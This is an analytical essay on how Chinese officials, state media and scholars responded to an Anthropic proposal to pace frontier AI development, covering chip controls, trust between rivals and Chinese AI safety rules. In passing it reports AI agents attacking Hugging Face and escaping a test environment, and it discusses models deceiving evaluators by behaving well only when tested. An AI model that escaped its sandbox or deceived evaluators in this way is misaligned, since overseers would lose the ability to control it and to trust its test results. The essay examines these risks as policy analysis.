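Amodei already wanted to preserve the American lead before he proposed pacing. According to *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026), he argued in a letter that July that China could not build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and that selling them could help the Communist Party achieve permanent military superiority or repress its own citizens. An Anthropic paper on the AI race in 2028 urged America and its allies "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". A Chinese reader of these documents would correctly conclude that the lead was a goal in itself as well as a way to make pacing possible.

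### The replies

The foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun answered a question about the essay on 14 September, two days after it appeared. He warned against fear-mongering and "confrontation and vicious competition", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). In the quoted remarks, he did not mention chips or a slowdown.

The accusation of containment came from Global Times, a state-run newspaper, which said in an editorial on Sunday that the essay was "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Some Western readers took the editorial for the government's verdict. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* attributed the "playbook" remark to Xi Jinping, whose words would carry far more weight than an editorial.

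Global Times also interviewed several Chinese researchers for a report republished by People's Daily Online as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). According to Stan, Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms policy, noted that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while advocating restrictions to slow it down. Xiao Qian, who works on AI governance at Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen, said that describing AI as decisive for national security turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure".

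Accounts of the commerce ministry's reply conflict. Stan, citing Global Times, reported that the ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". According to the Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, the ministry was answering a different document, an advisory from the previous week in which the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. The ministry called that claim groundless and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly. It may have responded to both documents, but if it was answering only the advisory, its reply is weak evidence of what Beijing thought of a slowdown.

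The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, also published an article that weekend, calling for China to speed up work on a system for managing AI security risks. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), from the San Diego public broadcaster KPBS, reports that he accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantages to hinder innovation elsewhere, in what seems to be the same article. The article appeared on Sunday, so he had probably written most of it before he could have read Amodei's essay. It suggests that a senior Chinese official can both regard AI as dangerous and suspect American motives.

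None of these replies named terms that China would accept, but the US government had also made no offer for China to match. Donald Trump said on Sunday that "whoever wins AI, wins", and on Monday he called the pressure to slow down part of a "SICK conspiracy". On 8 September his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had given a different reason for not slowing down: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quoted the remark. Bessent's reason for not offering a pause was that China would refuse one, which an offer would have tested.

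### The lock-in argument

The Chinese objection is that a slowdown would turn a temporary American lead into a lasting one. The United States is ahead, and if both countries slow down equally, it stays ahead. China could otherwise hope to catch up by getting more chips and learning from American models, but the essay called for Washington to close off both routes.

The American lead in AI is fairly small. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put China six to seven months behind. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gave a similar figure and estimated that the United States had about 16 times as much AI computing power. Suppose for simplicity that the lead is seven months and both countries progress at the same speed. If both slow to half speed, China takes 14 months instead of seven to reach the current American level, and the United States is still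 as far ahead as before. If only the United States slows to half speed, China catches up after 14 months.

Trump and Global Times could therefore both be right about whom a slowdown would favour. Trump was worried about one in which only Americans held back, whereas the newspaper objected to one in which China would have to cooperate while remaining short of chips.

However, a one-sided slowdown would probably help China less than this calculation suggests, because Chinese developers rely on following American ones. ChinaTalk estimated that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models, copy proven methods or otherwise benefit from coming second. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from them. ChinaTalk concluded that the United States could probably slow down on its own and keep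 its lead.

If ChinaTalk is right, the Americans would be giving up less than they appear to, which supports Chinese suspicion. But Washington would also not need China's agreement to stay ahead, so a wish to stay ahead poorly explains Amodei's interest in coordinating with Beijing.

The form of a limit also affects whether it locks in a lead. An equal speed limit preserves the gap, but a common ceiling lets the follower catch up once the leader reaches it, though chip controls would delay this. Countries that expected to lose from a speed limit might therefore accept a ceiling if they could get enough chips to reach it.

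The lock-in argument assumes that the American lead would shrink without a speed limit, but Amodei's main reason for pacing is also a reason to expect it to grow. If AI doubled the speed of American research while Chinese research continued at its current speed, a seven-month lead would grow to 19 months within a year. A speed limit that prevented the doubling would keep the lead at seven months. A Chinese official who believed Amodei's forecast should want that limit even if it left China behind, but one who expected China to catch up would see it as a trap. The apparent dispute about motives is therefore partly a disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

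China has made this kind of argument before. In July 1963, it denounced the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests except underground, as a "big fraud". The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had already tested bombs in the atmosphere and built arsenals, while China had not yet tested a bomb. China proposed a world conference on abolishing nuclear weapons instead, and tested its first bomb in October 1964. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, less than two months after its last announced test.

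This history suggests that China's concern about lock-in is real, since its position changed as it caught up. But better wording would probably not have satisfied Beijing in 1963, because it wanted the bomb. If China's leaders think about AI the same way, they might object to every joint limit until China has caught up, an outcome Amodei explicitly wants to prevent.

### How well the argument fits the essay

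The terms that the Chinese critics objected to come from the essay itself, which says that pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". It is therefore accurate to read the essay as a plan to slow down and stay ahead.

It is harder to argue that the safety case was a cover for containment. If Amodei had only wanted to hold China back, he could have kept asking for chip controls, as he had in July, without also asking American companies to slow down and admit outside evaluators. His safety reasons would be just as strong or weak if China had no AI industry, because they mostly concern failures at American companies, including incidents at Anthropic that he acknowledged were similar to OpenAI's, though less severe.

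Commercial interest is a more plausible hidden motive. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and common limits can protect established companies from newcomers. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind also supported the plan, but their companies are established developers that could benefit in the same way. Still, a company can believe in a proposal that benefits it, so a commercial motive would not show that the danger is not real.

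The New Indian Express criticised the essay more effectively by comparing it with a mathematical model of a two-player AI race. In one outcome, called "Subversion", the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. The column argued that Amodei had assumed China would sprint and had tried to prevent this by cutting off chips. In the model, though, the follower stops sprinting when it fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. The column noted that the essay devoted three paragraphs to chips and only one sentence to sharing AI incident data with Beijing.

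That sentence came closest to what the governments did next. Within two weeks of the essay's publication, China had agreed to the AI dialogue and incident channel, even though the chip restrictions were still in place. Beijing evidently did not distrust every American proposal on AI. But sharing information about accidents does not affect who is ahead, so a government that sincerely feared lock-in could accept the channel and still refuse a slowdown. China's acceptance is mainly evidence against the view that it would not cooperate on anything until Washington lifted the controls.

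### The chip rule of November 2026

The American rule of 16 November tightened controls on advanced chips. It took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, by the American account, agreed to pursue "joint guardrails". These signals were hard for Beijing to interpret. A Chinese official might have concluded that containment was the real policy and the guardrails were for show. But Trump had put off tougher limits before the trip, so the official could equally have thought the chip rule was open to bargaining. The rule could also have looked like the result of a dispute within the administration. Each conclusion would lead to a different decision about whether to accept an American limit.

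A government can want safety talks and still withhold technology. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted high-technology exports to the Soviet Union while Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on nuclear missiles. But the Soviet Union already had enough missiles to threaten the United States and did not need American parts to keep them. Chinese AI companies, by contrast, want American chips to develop the systems that a pacing agreement would limit. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked in the Los Angeles Times what cooperation on safety could look like if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power.

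The order of events also favoured the suspicious reading. In September Amodei had asked the US government to tighten controls on China and to support a slowdown at home. By late November the government had tightened the controls but had not required any American developer to slow down. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and according to Amodei a voluntary White House accord had encouraged other companies to take similar steps. Anthropic would also soon delay its next model. Beijing could easily have concluded that Washington had adopted the part of the plan that hurt China.

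The rule did not necessarily come from the essay. The scandal over Nvidia chips that allegedly reached China may have given the administration a more immediate reason to act, and the American government was restricting chip exports years before Amodei wrote about pacing.

Loosening export controls can also serve a strategic purpose. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic* argued that the US had deliberately let Chinese developers use advanced chips in offshore data centres. In the column's account, this drew business away from Chinese chip factories and might have let Washington monitor the data. The column presented the policy as a sensible trade-off, and cited a report that renewed controls were already slowing Chinese developers. A Chinese official who read it would have reason to suspect a strategic motive behind the next American concession too.

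### Why a sincere promise is hard to believe

Even if Washington sincerely offered fairer terms, China might still refuse, because sincerity now does not guarantee how a government will behave once it is much stronger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this problem for a country that gains a decisive advantage from AI.

They use "restraint" in a narrower sense than in "restraint initiative". For them, it means that the United States would choose not to threaten another country's survival even if AI made it easy to do so. This definition does not cover slowing AI development, so a government could show restraint in their sense while racing ahead, or slow down without giving any such assurance. But their analysis bears on pacing because a follower that agrees to hold back is also trusting the leader not to misuse its lead.

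The power-shift problem is that a promise must still hold after the balance of power changes. Suppose Washington would lose 10 units of reputation and trade by breaking a promise, and gain five by exploiting China. It would then keep the promise. But if a decisive advantage in AI raised the gain to 100, the same penalty would no longer deter it. Good behaviour in the meantime is not very reassuring either, since even an aggressive government would have good reason to behave well until it had the advantage.

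The type-shift problem is that a government's intentions can change. Voters may choose a new president, or the same officials may become more ambitious as they gain power. In 2015 the United States agreed to ease sanctions on Iran in exchange for limits on its nuclear programme. It left the agreement in 2018 under a different president, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. If each of the next three administrations had an 80% chance of keeping a promise to China, the chance that all three would keep it would be about 51%.

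Making a public promise to bind a leader may not overcome either problem. Patell and Guest doubted that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited. Chinese promises are no easier to believe. Xi faces no election, so domestic opponents have even fewer ways to punish him for breaking a promise, and his successor might have different aims.

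This analysis is theoretical and does not show what Chinese leaders think. It also leaves room for agreement, because reassurance should be easier if a rival is unsure that AI can provide a decisive advantage, or that the United States would abuse one. Beijing might then not need complete confidence in American intentions.

Verification would help with promises about current conduct, but pacing is hard to verify from outside. The New Indian Express contrasted it with the missile limits that Amodei cited as a model. Satellites could count missile launchers, but a data centre training a new AI model looks the same from outside as one running an existing model. Amodei hoped that embedded evaluators would make companies' commitments verifiable, and he named METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's reports might reassure American regulators, but Beijing has little reason to rely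 on an American organisation that has access to American companies by invitation.

Chinese observers may also attribute the intentions of American companies to the US government. Research cited by Patell and Guest found that Chinese military researchers saw the capabilities of Google DeepMind, which made the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. American agencies had accused Chinese developers of copying Anthropic's Claude only days before Amodei's essay, so Anthropic and the government might well have seemed to be working together. Trump's rejection of the plan was good evidence that they were not cooperating, at least on pacing.

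### Reactive devaluation

Chinese officials might also dislike an American proposal mainly because of who made it. The psychologist Lee Ross described two of the original experiments on this tendency in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995).

In the first, Constance Stillinger, Ross and colleagues asked American passers-by about a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to halve their long-range nuclear weapons at once and abolish nuclear weapons over about 15 years. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had proposed it. The researchers told some people this and told others that it came from President Reagan or from unnamed analysts. Of those who thought it was Gorbachev's plan, 44% reacted favourably, compared with 90% of those who thought it was Reagan's. The figure for those who thought it was the analysts' fell in between.

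The second experiment concerned a campaign to get Stanford University to sell its investments in companies doing business in South Africa under apartheid. Students compared two compromises. The university could sell some of the investments immediately, or it could set a two-year deadline for political change and sell all of them if South Africa missed it. When the researchers said that Stanford was about to choose the deadline, 85% of students rated the immediate sale as the bigger concession. When they said Stanford was about to choose the immediate sale, only 40% did.

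The participants were American students and members of the public, so the percentages cannot be applied to Chinese officials, who have time to study a text and advisers to explain it. Discounting an adversary's proposal can also be reasonable. If Gorbachev wanted a treaty, that was some evidence that it was good for the Soviet Union, and most passers-by could not judge the details. The Stanford result is harder to explain this way, because the same university would have offered both compromises.

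Reactive devaluation would lead Chinese officials to like the same pacing plan better if it came from a Chinese scientist, the UN or a neutral country. The September replies cannot show whether this bias played a part, because the essay named China as a danger and asked for measures against it, and a Chinese reader could have objected to that without knowing who wrote it. American officials are presumably just as prone to the bias, and would probably have liked China's calls for global AI rules better if an ally had made them.

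### Suspicion as a reason and as an excuse

Suspicion is an excuse if China would refuse the limit anyway and mentions containment only because it sounds better than the real reason, such as wanting to catch up without restrictions. China might say the same things publicly if its suspicion were sincere, so private documents and actions that require sacrifice are better evidence than public statements.

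On that basis, much of the suspicion appears to be sincere. The military researchers' writings about DeepMind that Patell and Guest cited are more informative than Guo's remarks, because researchers have less reason than a spokesperson to perform for foreign reporters. China has also acted as though it distrusted American supplies. Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025, then said in July that it would let them resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Chinese regulators then summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks and discouraged companies from buying the chip, even though Chinese developers were short of computing power.

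That episode also shows why lifting a restriction might not be enough. Beijing had complained about being denied chips, but was cool towards them once they became available. The complaint may have been partly an excuse, and Beijing also wanted to support its own chipmakers. But a government that sincerely feared dependence would also be wary of a supplier that had just cut it off and hoped to make its customers addicted.

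If Americans revised a pacing proposal to remove the chip restrictions, the penalties for distillation and the aim of a permanent US lead, a sincerely suspicious China would probably become more interested. It might not accept at once, but it would probably ask about verification, suggest wording or send technical experts. If the suspicion is an excuse, Chinese officials would probably find a new objection, or repeat the charge of containment without identifying the clause they mean. If the problem is reactive devaluation, meaning that China discounts the proposal because of who made it, better terms from the same American author would probably help only a little, and a new author would help more.

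Because of the power-shift and type-shift problems, a refusal under the improved terms would be weaker evidence than it seems that China's suspicion is an excuse. Suppose, for illustration, that China would engage with the revised proposal with probability 0.4 if its suspicion were sincere and 0.1 if it were an excuse. An analyst who initially put the probability of sincerity at 50% would raise that estimate to 80% if China engaged, but would lower it only to 40% if China did not.

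Nobody has tested how China would respond if the US offered to slow down AI development and lifted its chip restrictions. In his November essay, Amodei again paired coordination with export controls and wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The US government has not offered to slow down on any terms, and removing all the chip restrictions as a test would be risky if American worries about Chinese military AI are justified.

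An easier test would use a limit that has little effect on who is ahead. The lowest level of Amodei's plan, a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, would not require China to accept a permanent disadvantage or the United States to sell it any chips. If Washington offered only this ban and Beijing again objected to containment, the objection would look much more like an excuse. A reporter asked the foreign ministry about AI and biological weapons at a press conference in September, but that did not test how Beijing would respond to an American offer.

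## A different reading of the risk

Even a Chinese government that fully trusted American motives might decline to slow AI development, because it might weigh the danger differently. Chinese officials, scholars and company leaders have written a good deal about what worries them. Much of this writing is in Chinese for domestic readers, and some of it appeared before Amodei proposed pacing in September 2026, so that earlier writing cannot have been invented as an excuse for rejecting his plan.

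### Three disagreements

People who say that China sees the risk differently may mean one of three things. Chinese leaders may think a catastrophe is less likely than Amodei does. They may agree with him about the likelihood but rank other dangers higher, such as falling behind, social instability or dependence on foreign technology. Or they may accept the danger but prefer another remedy.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how each can lead to the same refusal. Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a country a loss of L, and a slowdown would remove a fraction r of that risk at a cost of C. The slowdown is worth having if p × r × L is greater than C. With p at 10%, r at 20%, L at 1,000 units and C at 10, the slowdown prevents an expected loss of 20 units, so a government should accept it.

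A government that puts the probability at 4% expects a slowdown to save only 8 units, so it declines. A government that agrees on 10% but expects to lose 30 units by falling behind also declines. So does one that accepts all the other numbers but thinks a slowdown would remove only 5% of the risk, which would save 5 units.

Washington would need a different response in each case. New evidence about dangerous models might change the first government's mind. It would matter less to the second, which would want chips or some guarantee against being left behind. The third would want a better-designed limit.

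The fear of falling behind overlaps with the lock-in argument, but it does not depend on any view of American motives, because a country can fall behind a rival that means it no harm.

Governments may also believe what suits them. A country that is behind in AI has an obvious reason to conclude that the danger is small, and so does a country that wants to keep its lead. Trump dismissed fears of human extinction as a fraud in the same week that Beijing warned against fear-mongering, according to Enikos, a Greek news site relaying the Guardian. An analyst who takes Trump's scepticism as his real opinion has no good reason to treat the same scepticism in Beijing as insincere.

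### How likely Chinese writers think catastrophe is

Some Chinese writers think the danger is exaggerated, and anyone who agrees has little reason to accept the sacrifices of a slowdown. In June 2026 *Hongqi Wengao*, a journal from the publisher of the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, printed three scholars' views under the title *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI gets, the more we need what?"). One of them, Yang Jianlei (2026), argued that AI is a production tool with no consciousness or values of its own, and that panic about machines replacing people is a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic misjudgement.

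Six weeks later, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, 2026), took the danger more seriously. It was a response to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that July. It retold the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up the whole planet to do so. The point of the story is that an AI needs no malice to do great harm, which answers Yang's argument that AI has no will of its own. The commentary cited both the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that humans lose control completely and Yann LeCun's view that such fears are overblown, and concluded that more and more people regard the risk as real.

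Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, is more worried than either. He told the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July that the risk of AI replacing humans and driving them extinct had always existed, according to Sina. In January, People's Daily had published an interview with him about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026). China Daily published English extracts the next month as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with "Better slow than sorry" in the headline and a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's. The idea of going slowly is evidently not taboo, since a Chinese scientist could argue for it in the Party's main newspaper, but the interview does not show that the Party agrees with him.

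Chinese opinion on AI catastrophe varies widely, as it does in the United States, so quoting a single Chinese author as the Chinese view probably misleads readers.

### What Chinese laboratory leaders expect

Leaders of Chinese AI companies mostly describe self-improving systems as something to build. In June the South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (2026) described Chinese developers as trying to close the gap with Anthropic on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to create more capable ones. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that by November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese companies were coming to believe in artificial general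 intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, but not in superintelligence.

Research on Chinese scientists suggests the same. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that more and more of them see self-improvement as a promising route to AGI, but they do not expect a rapid explosion in which software keeps rewriting itself. It also notes that the latest Five-Year Plan treats AGI as a separate goal from general-purpose large models. That counts against the common view that Beijing cares only about putting today's AI to work in factories and hospitals, which The Wire China has also called a misconception. Some Chinese scholars do favor that focus, though. Di, in *China’s AI Strategy*, praised practical applications over "speculative breakthroughs towards AGI".

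Scarce computing power may be one reason to expect slower progress. At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, Yao Shunyu of Tencent named lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips, as one of the main bottlenecks, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Researchers always waiting for chips may find it hard to imagine AI doubling its own abilities in a few weeks. They could be wrong if a system found ways to improve itself with little extra computing power, and Americans, who have far more chips, might well discover that first.

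Amodei's main reason for pacing is that self-improving AI could outpace human control, and this disagreement is about how likely that is. A laboratory leader who expects self-improvement to be gradual can take ordinary safety seriously and still see no need to limit the pace of development.

Some Chinese AI developers do seem to take the risk seriously. Xiao (2026) wrote in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Zhipu had recently emphasized safety evaluation and responsible deployment when speaking about AGI. But she was arguing for US-China talks in an American magazine, so she had reason to stress what the two sides agree on. Enikos also quoted a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, as saying that Chinese companies run fewer voluntary tests than American ones.

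### The *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, *Qiushi* published a much starker warning. According to jacquesthibs, the article said that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

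Readers disagree about whether the article signals a change of policy, and some think it expresses only the journal's own view. Some Chinese readers also take its key term, *zhineng baofa*, to mean a looser "intelligence burst", which could describe a boom in AI products as easily as a runaway process. But the clause about human survival makes this milder reading hard to defend for the article as a whole. The article did not call for slowing down.

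The best argument that it is significant is the contrast with what the same publisher printed earlier in the year. A July commentary in *Qiushi* by Wen Ping (2026), another pen name, was titled *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever be a tool of humans"). A tool in Yang's sense does not develop goals of its own. An editor at the Party's theoretical journal would probably also hesitate to print a warning about human survival in the week of a summit with the American president.

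If Beijing had changed its policy, however, other senior figures should have started to repeat the new language, and in the following weeks they mostly did not. Xi's published remarks in Shenzhen went no further than his usual call for human control. Ten days after the *Qiushi* article, the head of a research institute linked to China's intelligence services wrote about threats to national security on the front page of another Party newspaper. As described in Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), his article discussed AI at length without mentioning a threat to human survival. The *Qiushi* article most likely made it easier for others to discuss the subject without committing the leadership to anything. It is still good evidence against the idea that Beijing regards extinction as a purely American worry.

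### The dangers that come first

Chinese officials usually give other dangers more space. In May, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu, 2026) presented faster AI development as a strategic question for the country. Yu runs the research academy attached to the industry ministry, so he could be expected to favour growth, but he was citing Xi's instructions. Yang, who called AI a tool, was more worried about high-end training chips, for which China still depended on others, and about software frameworks controlled by foreign companies.

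China's dependence on foreign suppliers could be a reason for or against a joint slowdown. A slower race would give Chinese factories more time to learn to make advanced chips before the most powerful systems arrive. But it would also limit what China could do with those chips. A government that cared about dependence above all might therefore accept a slowdown of a few years but would reject a permanent one.

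Fu Xiaoqiang, the institute head who wrote after the Shenzhen meeting, was mainly worried about information and social order. He warned, according to Hoje Macau, that deepfakes, biased algorithms and the manipulation of people's thinking could damage social trust, affect public emotions and interfere with state decisions. He also accused unnamed countries of using their technological superiority to contain rivals, and wanted China to rely less on foreign technology. He thought technology was advancing faster than institutions, a complaint Amodei might have made, but Fu's solution was faster legislation and a national network that would use AI to detect threats.

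Foreign commentators have noticed the same priorities. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing's more immediate fear was that AI would help people tear society apart. Puel wrote in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (2026) that China's AI race was inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. A government with that priority could welcome strict control of what chatbots say without wanting to limit how capable they become.

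Unemployment fits the ranking less well. Chen Deli of DeepSeek told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that AI could eliminate most jobs within 10 to 20 years and shake society to its foundations, according to Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026). Yet three months earlier the Chinese cabinet had set targets for AI to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030. If ministers ranked social instability first and believed Chen, they would hardly want to move so fast. They may not believe him, or they may think a stagnant economy is the greater threat to order.

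### Framework 3.0

The fullest official list of AI risks in China is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a cybersecurity standards body, has issued a version every September since 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the second version, which covered the abuse of open-source models and loss of control, as a comprehensive statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. TC260 published version 3.0 within days of Amodei's essay, so the drafters must have done most of their work before they could read the essay.

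Version 3.0 includes three risks that American safety researchers would recognise, the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. The first is recursive self-improvement. The second is that a model may deceive its evaluators, for example by behaving well only when it detects a test, which would make the results worthless. The third is that a model may escape its test environment, as OpenAI's agents had done in July. The framework also asks developers to check safety during training, before a product exists.

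Gabriel Wagner of Concordia, a Beijing-based consultancy, told the Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government had more common ground than people might assume, Enikos reported. He seems to be right about how the two describe the danger. He also described self-improvement as hypothetical for now, while Amodei thought it had begun.

But the framework is guidance. A company can ignore it without breaking the law, and it gives outsiders no legal right to inspect a model in training.

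### The binding rules on generative AI

China's binding rules address a different stage. The Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply when a company offers such a service to the public in mainland China. Some services must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch, and providers have continuing duties to control content, protect users and label AI output. Regulators may also inspect training data and algorithms, so the rules also extend to training, as Zhao pointed out.

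Regulators mostly look for harmful content, which is very different from checking whether a model can copy itself to another company's servers. SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025, sets safety requirements for these services. It lists 31 risks in training data and generated content, beginning with violations of socialist core values.

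| | Framework 3.0 | Interim Measures | Amodei's embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | AI developers, among others | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | Developers of the most capable models |
| When it applies | Includes training | Mostly at launch and afterwards, with duties on training data | Throughout development |
| Self-improvement, deception and escape | Named as risks | Not the main concern | Evaluators would test for agreed dangers |
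| Legal force | None | Binding | Voluntary |

The Interim Measures exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public. They would therefore not cover a laboratory that kept its best model in-house and used it to build the next one, which is the situation Amodei fears most. Zhao identified two other gaps. A developer that releases a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download may not be providing a service, and it cannot recall the copies. AI agents are also hard to govern through a single provider. Both gaps matter in China, where leading companies often publish their weights.

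### Other remedies

The third kind of disagreement is clearest in Chinese writers' proposals. Zhong Yan wrote in July that the answer was to speed up governance while developing AI, never to refuse to develop or use it. The commentary called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings, emergency response, clear limits on what an agent may decide, and records of what it does. It also blamed the attack on American policy's weak attention to safety, and criticised the European Union for regulating so strictly that it held back innovation.

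Gao Wen, the laboratory director who called development paramount in December, made an exception that the headlines left out. According to a TASS report relaying the South China Morning Post, he would restrict systems that might exceed their design or change their own goals, which are close to the systems Amodei is worried about. A regulator can find such systems only by testing models closely, preferably before release. Someone who accepts Gao's exception should therefore want something like embedded evaluators, even while rejecting a general slowdown.

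Liu Chong, a Chinese scholar of international security, has proposed graded levels of risk, each with its own response, in place of a fixed red line. With a red line, governments agree in advance on one thing that no AI system may do, and they need not act until a system does it. Under a graded scheme, they could respond earlier and more mildly, much as Chinese weather services issue blue, yellow, orange and red warnings. For example, signs of deception in a test might lead to more testing, while a confirmed escape might lead to a shutdown and a call to the other government.

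A graded scheme has practical advantages. Two rivals may find it easier to agree on a small first step than on the exact point of catastrophe, and a government that has crossed a red line has a strong reason to deny it. But a graded scheme can also let everyone respond mildly forever, so its value depends on what the top level requires. If the top level required developers to stop, the scheme would contain a red line and be compatible with much of what Amodei wants. If it required only consultation, Americans would be right to see the scheme as a way to avoid a limit.

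China also prefers larger forums. In July, Xi opened an AI conference in Shanghai where 29 countries signed on as founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Beijing Review's *Adapting to Change, Acting by Circumstances* (2026). The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* proposed a system centred on the United Nations. Such bodies could spread common standards and help poorer countries, but they would struggle to detect a dangerous model during training unless members gave inspectors access to their laboratories.

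### Would the concern show at home?

On a popular charitable reading, which combines these points, China shares the concern but rejects the remedy. Supporters of this reading tend to overlook what a government that feared loss of control but distrusted an American slowdown could still do to protect itself from its own companies. Without trusting Washington, it could require developers to test for dangerous capabilities during training, give outside evaluators access, make companies report model escapes, or block a model because of what it can do rather than what it says.

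China has taken some steps in that direction. According to Zhao, its internet regulator called on 1 September for vigilance over advanced models bypassing sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them. In July TC260 issued a guide on using AI agents securely, and on 18 September it opened a consultation on a guide to building them. Concordia sees a shift from controlling what AI says to controlling what it does. Researchers in China also test models for deception, self-replication and uncontrolled self-improvement.

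The binding steps are missing, since both guides are voluntary and Chinese rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory. In July, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* presented hypothetical scenarios for how Beijing might react to a Chinese model with dangerous hacking abilities. In one, the government quietly tightened its licensing to check for those abilities as well as unacceptable political content. In another, leading developers had to share such models with ministries and large companies before release. Steps like these would show that Beijing's concern extends to dangerous capabilities.

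These gaps are better evidence against shared concern than Beijing's silence on pacing, because lock-in, face and linkage do not explain the gaps. They are not conclusive, because tighter rules would still slow Chinese companies somewhat as they try to catch up, and Beijing may think its models are not yet capable enough to need such rules.

A sceptic would add that documents without enforcement are weak evidence of sincerity. Any government can publish a list of dangers, and an insincere one would gain some goodwill abroad by doing so. The usual answer is that American commitments, including the White House accord and embedded evaluators, are largely voluntary too. An important exception is a California law, in effect since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The Carnegie researcher quoted by Enikos thought neither government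 was prepared for a loss-of-control incident.

That answer is fair to China, but it shows only that an analyst cannot dismiss Framework 3.0 as empty while crediting the White House accord, not that either government is sincere. American companies have also made voluntary sacrifices, such as Anthropic's six-week delay, and a Chinese equivalent would be stronger evidence than another version of the framework.

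Chinese guidance sometimes becomes a national standard. The November 2025 standard for generative AI grew out of a technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024, about 20 months earlier. If the items on self-improvement and escape followed the same path, they would appear in a national standard by about the middle of 2028. Loss of control was already in version 2.0, so if it were still only advice in a fourth or fifth version, that would begin to look like a decision not to act.

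### What this explanation predicts

If Beijing really reads the risk differently, Chinese authors writing for domestic readers should give much the same reasons as officials give foreigners. On the whole they do. Seven weeks before Amodei's essay, Zhong Yan argued for governing AI while developing it, and Gao said something similar in December. The November warning in *Qiushi* expresses more alarm than the ministry's remarks about fear-mongering, which counts against the view that Beijing exaggerates its concern for foreign audiences. But Party publications follow a common line, so ten articles that agree may amount to only one piece of evidence. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, also warned that apparent international consensus on AI risks can hide a paradox in how countries govern them.

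If this reading is right, China should also act most firmly on the risks it ranks highest, and it does. It has kept a registry of algorithms since 2022, its binding rules concentrate on content, and in 2026 it issued national rules to limit emotional dependence on AI companions. This pattern counts against the claim that Beijing is careless about AI in general, although a government that cared only about its own control would have written many of the same rules.

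If this reading is right, China should respond when the evidence changes. Within two weeks of the Hugging Face attack, a commentary on a Party website acknowledged the risk. In September, the internet regulator warned about sandboxes, and Framework 3.0 mentioned escape from test environments. The framework was due that month anyway, and Chinese writers had discussed loss of control for years, so the attack probably influenced the wording more than the timing.

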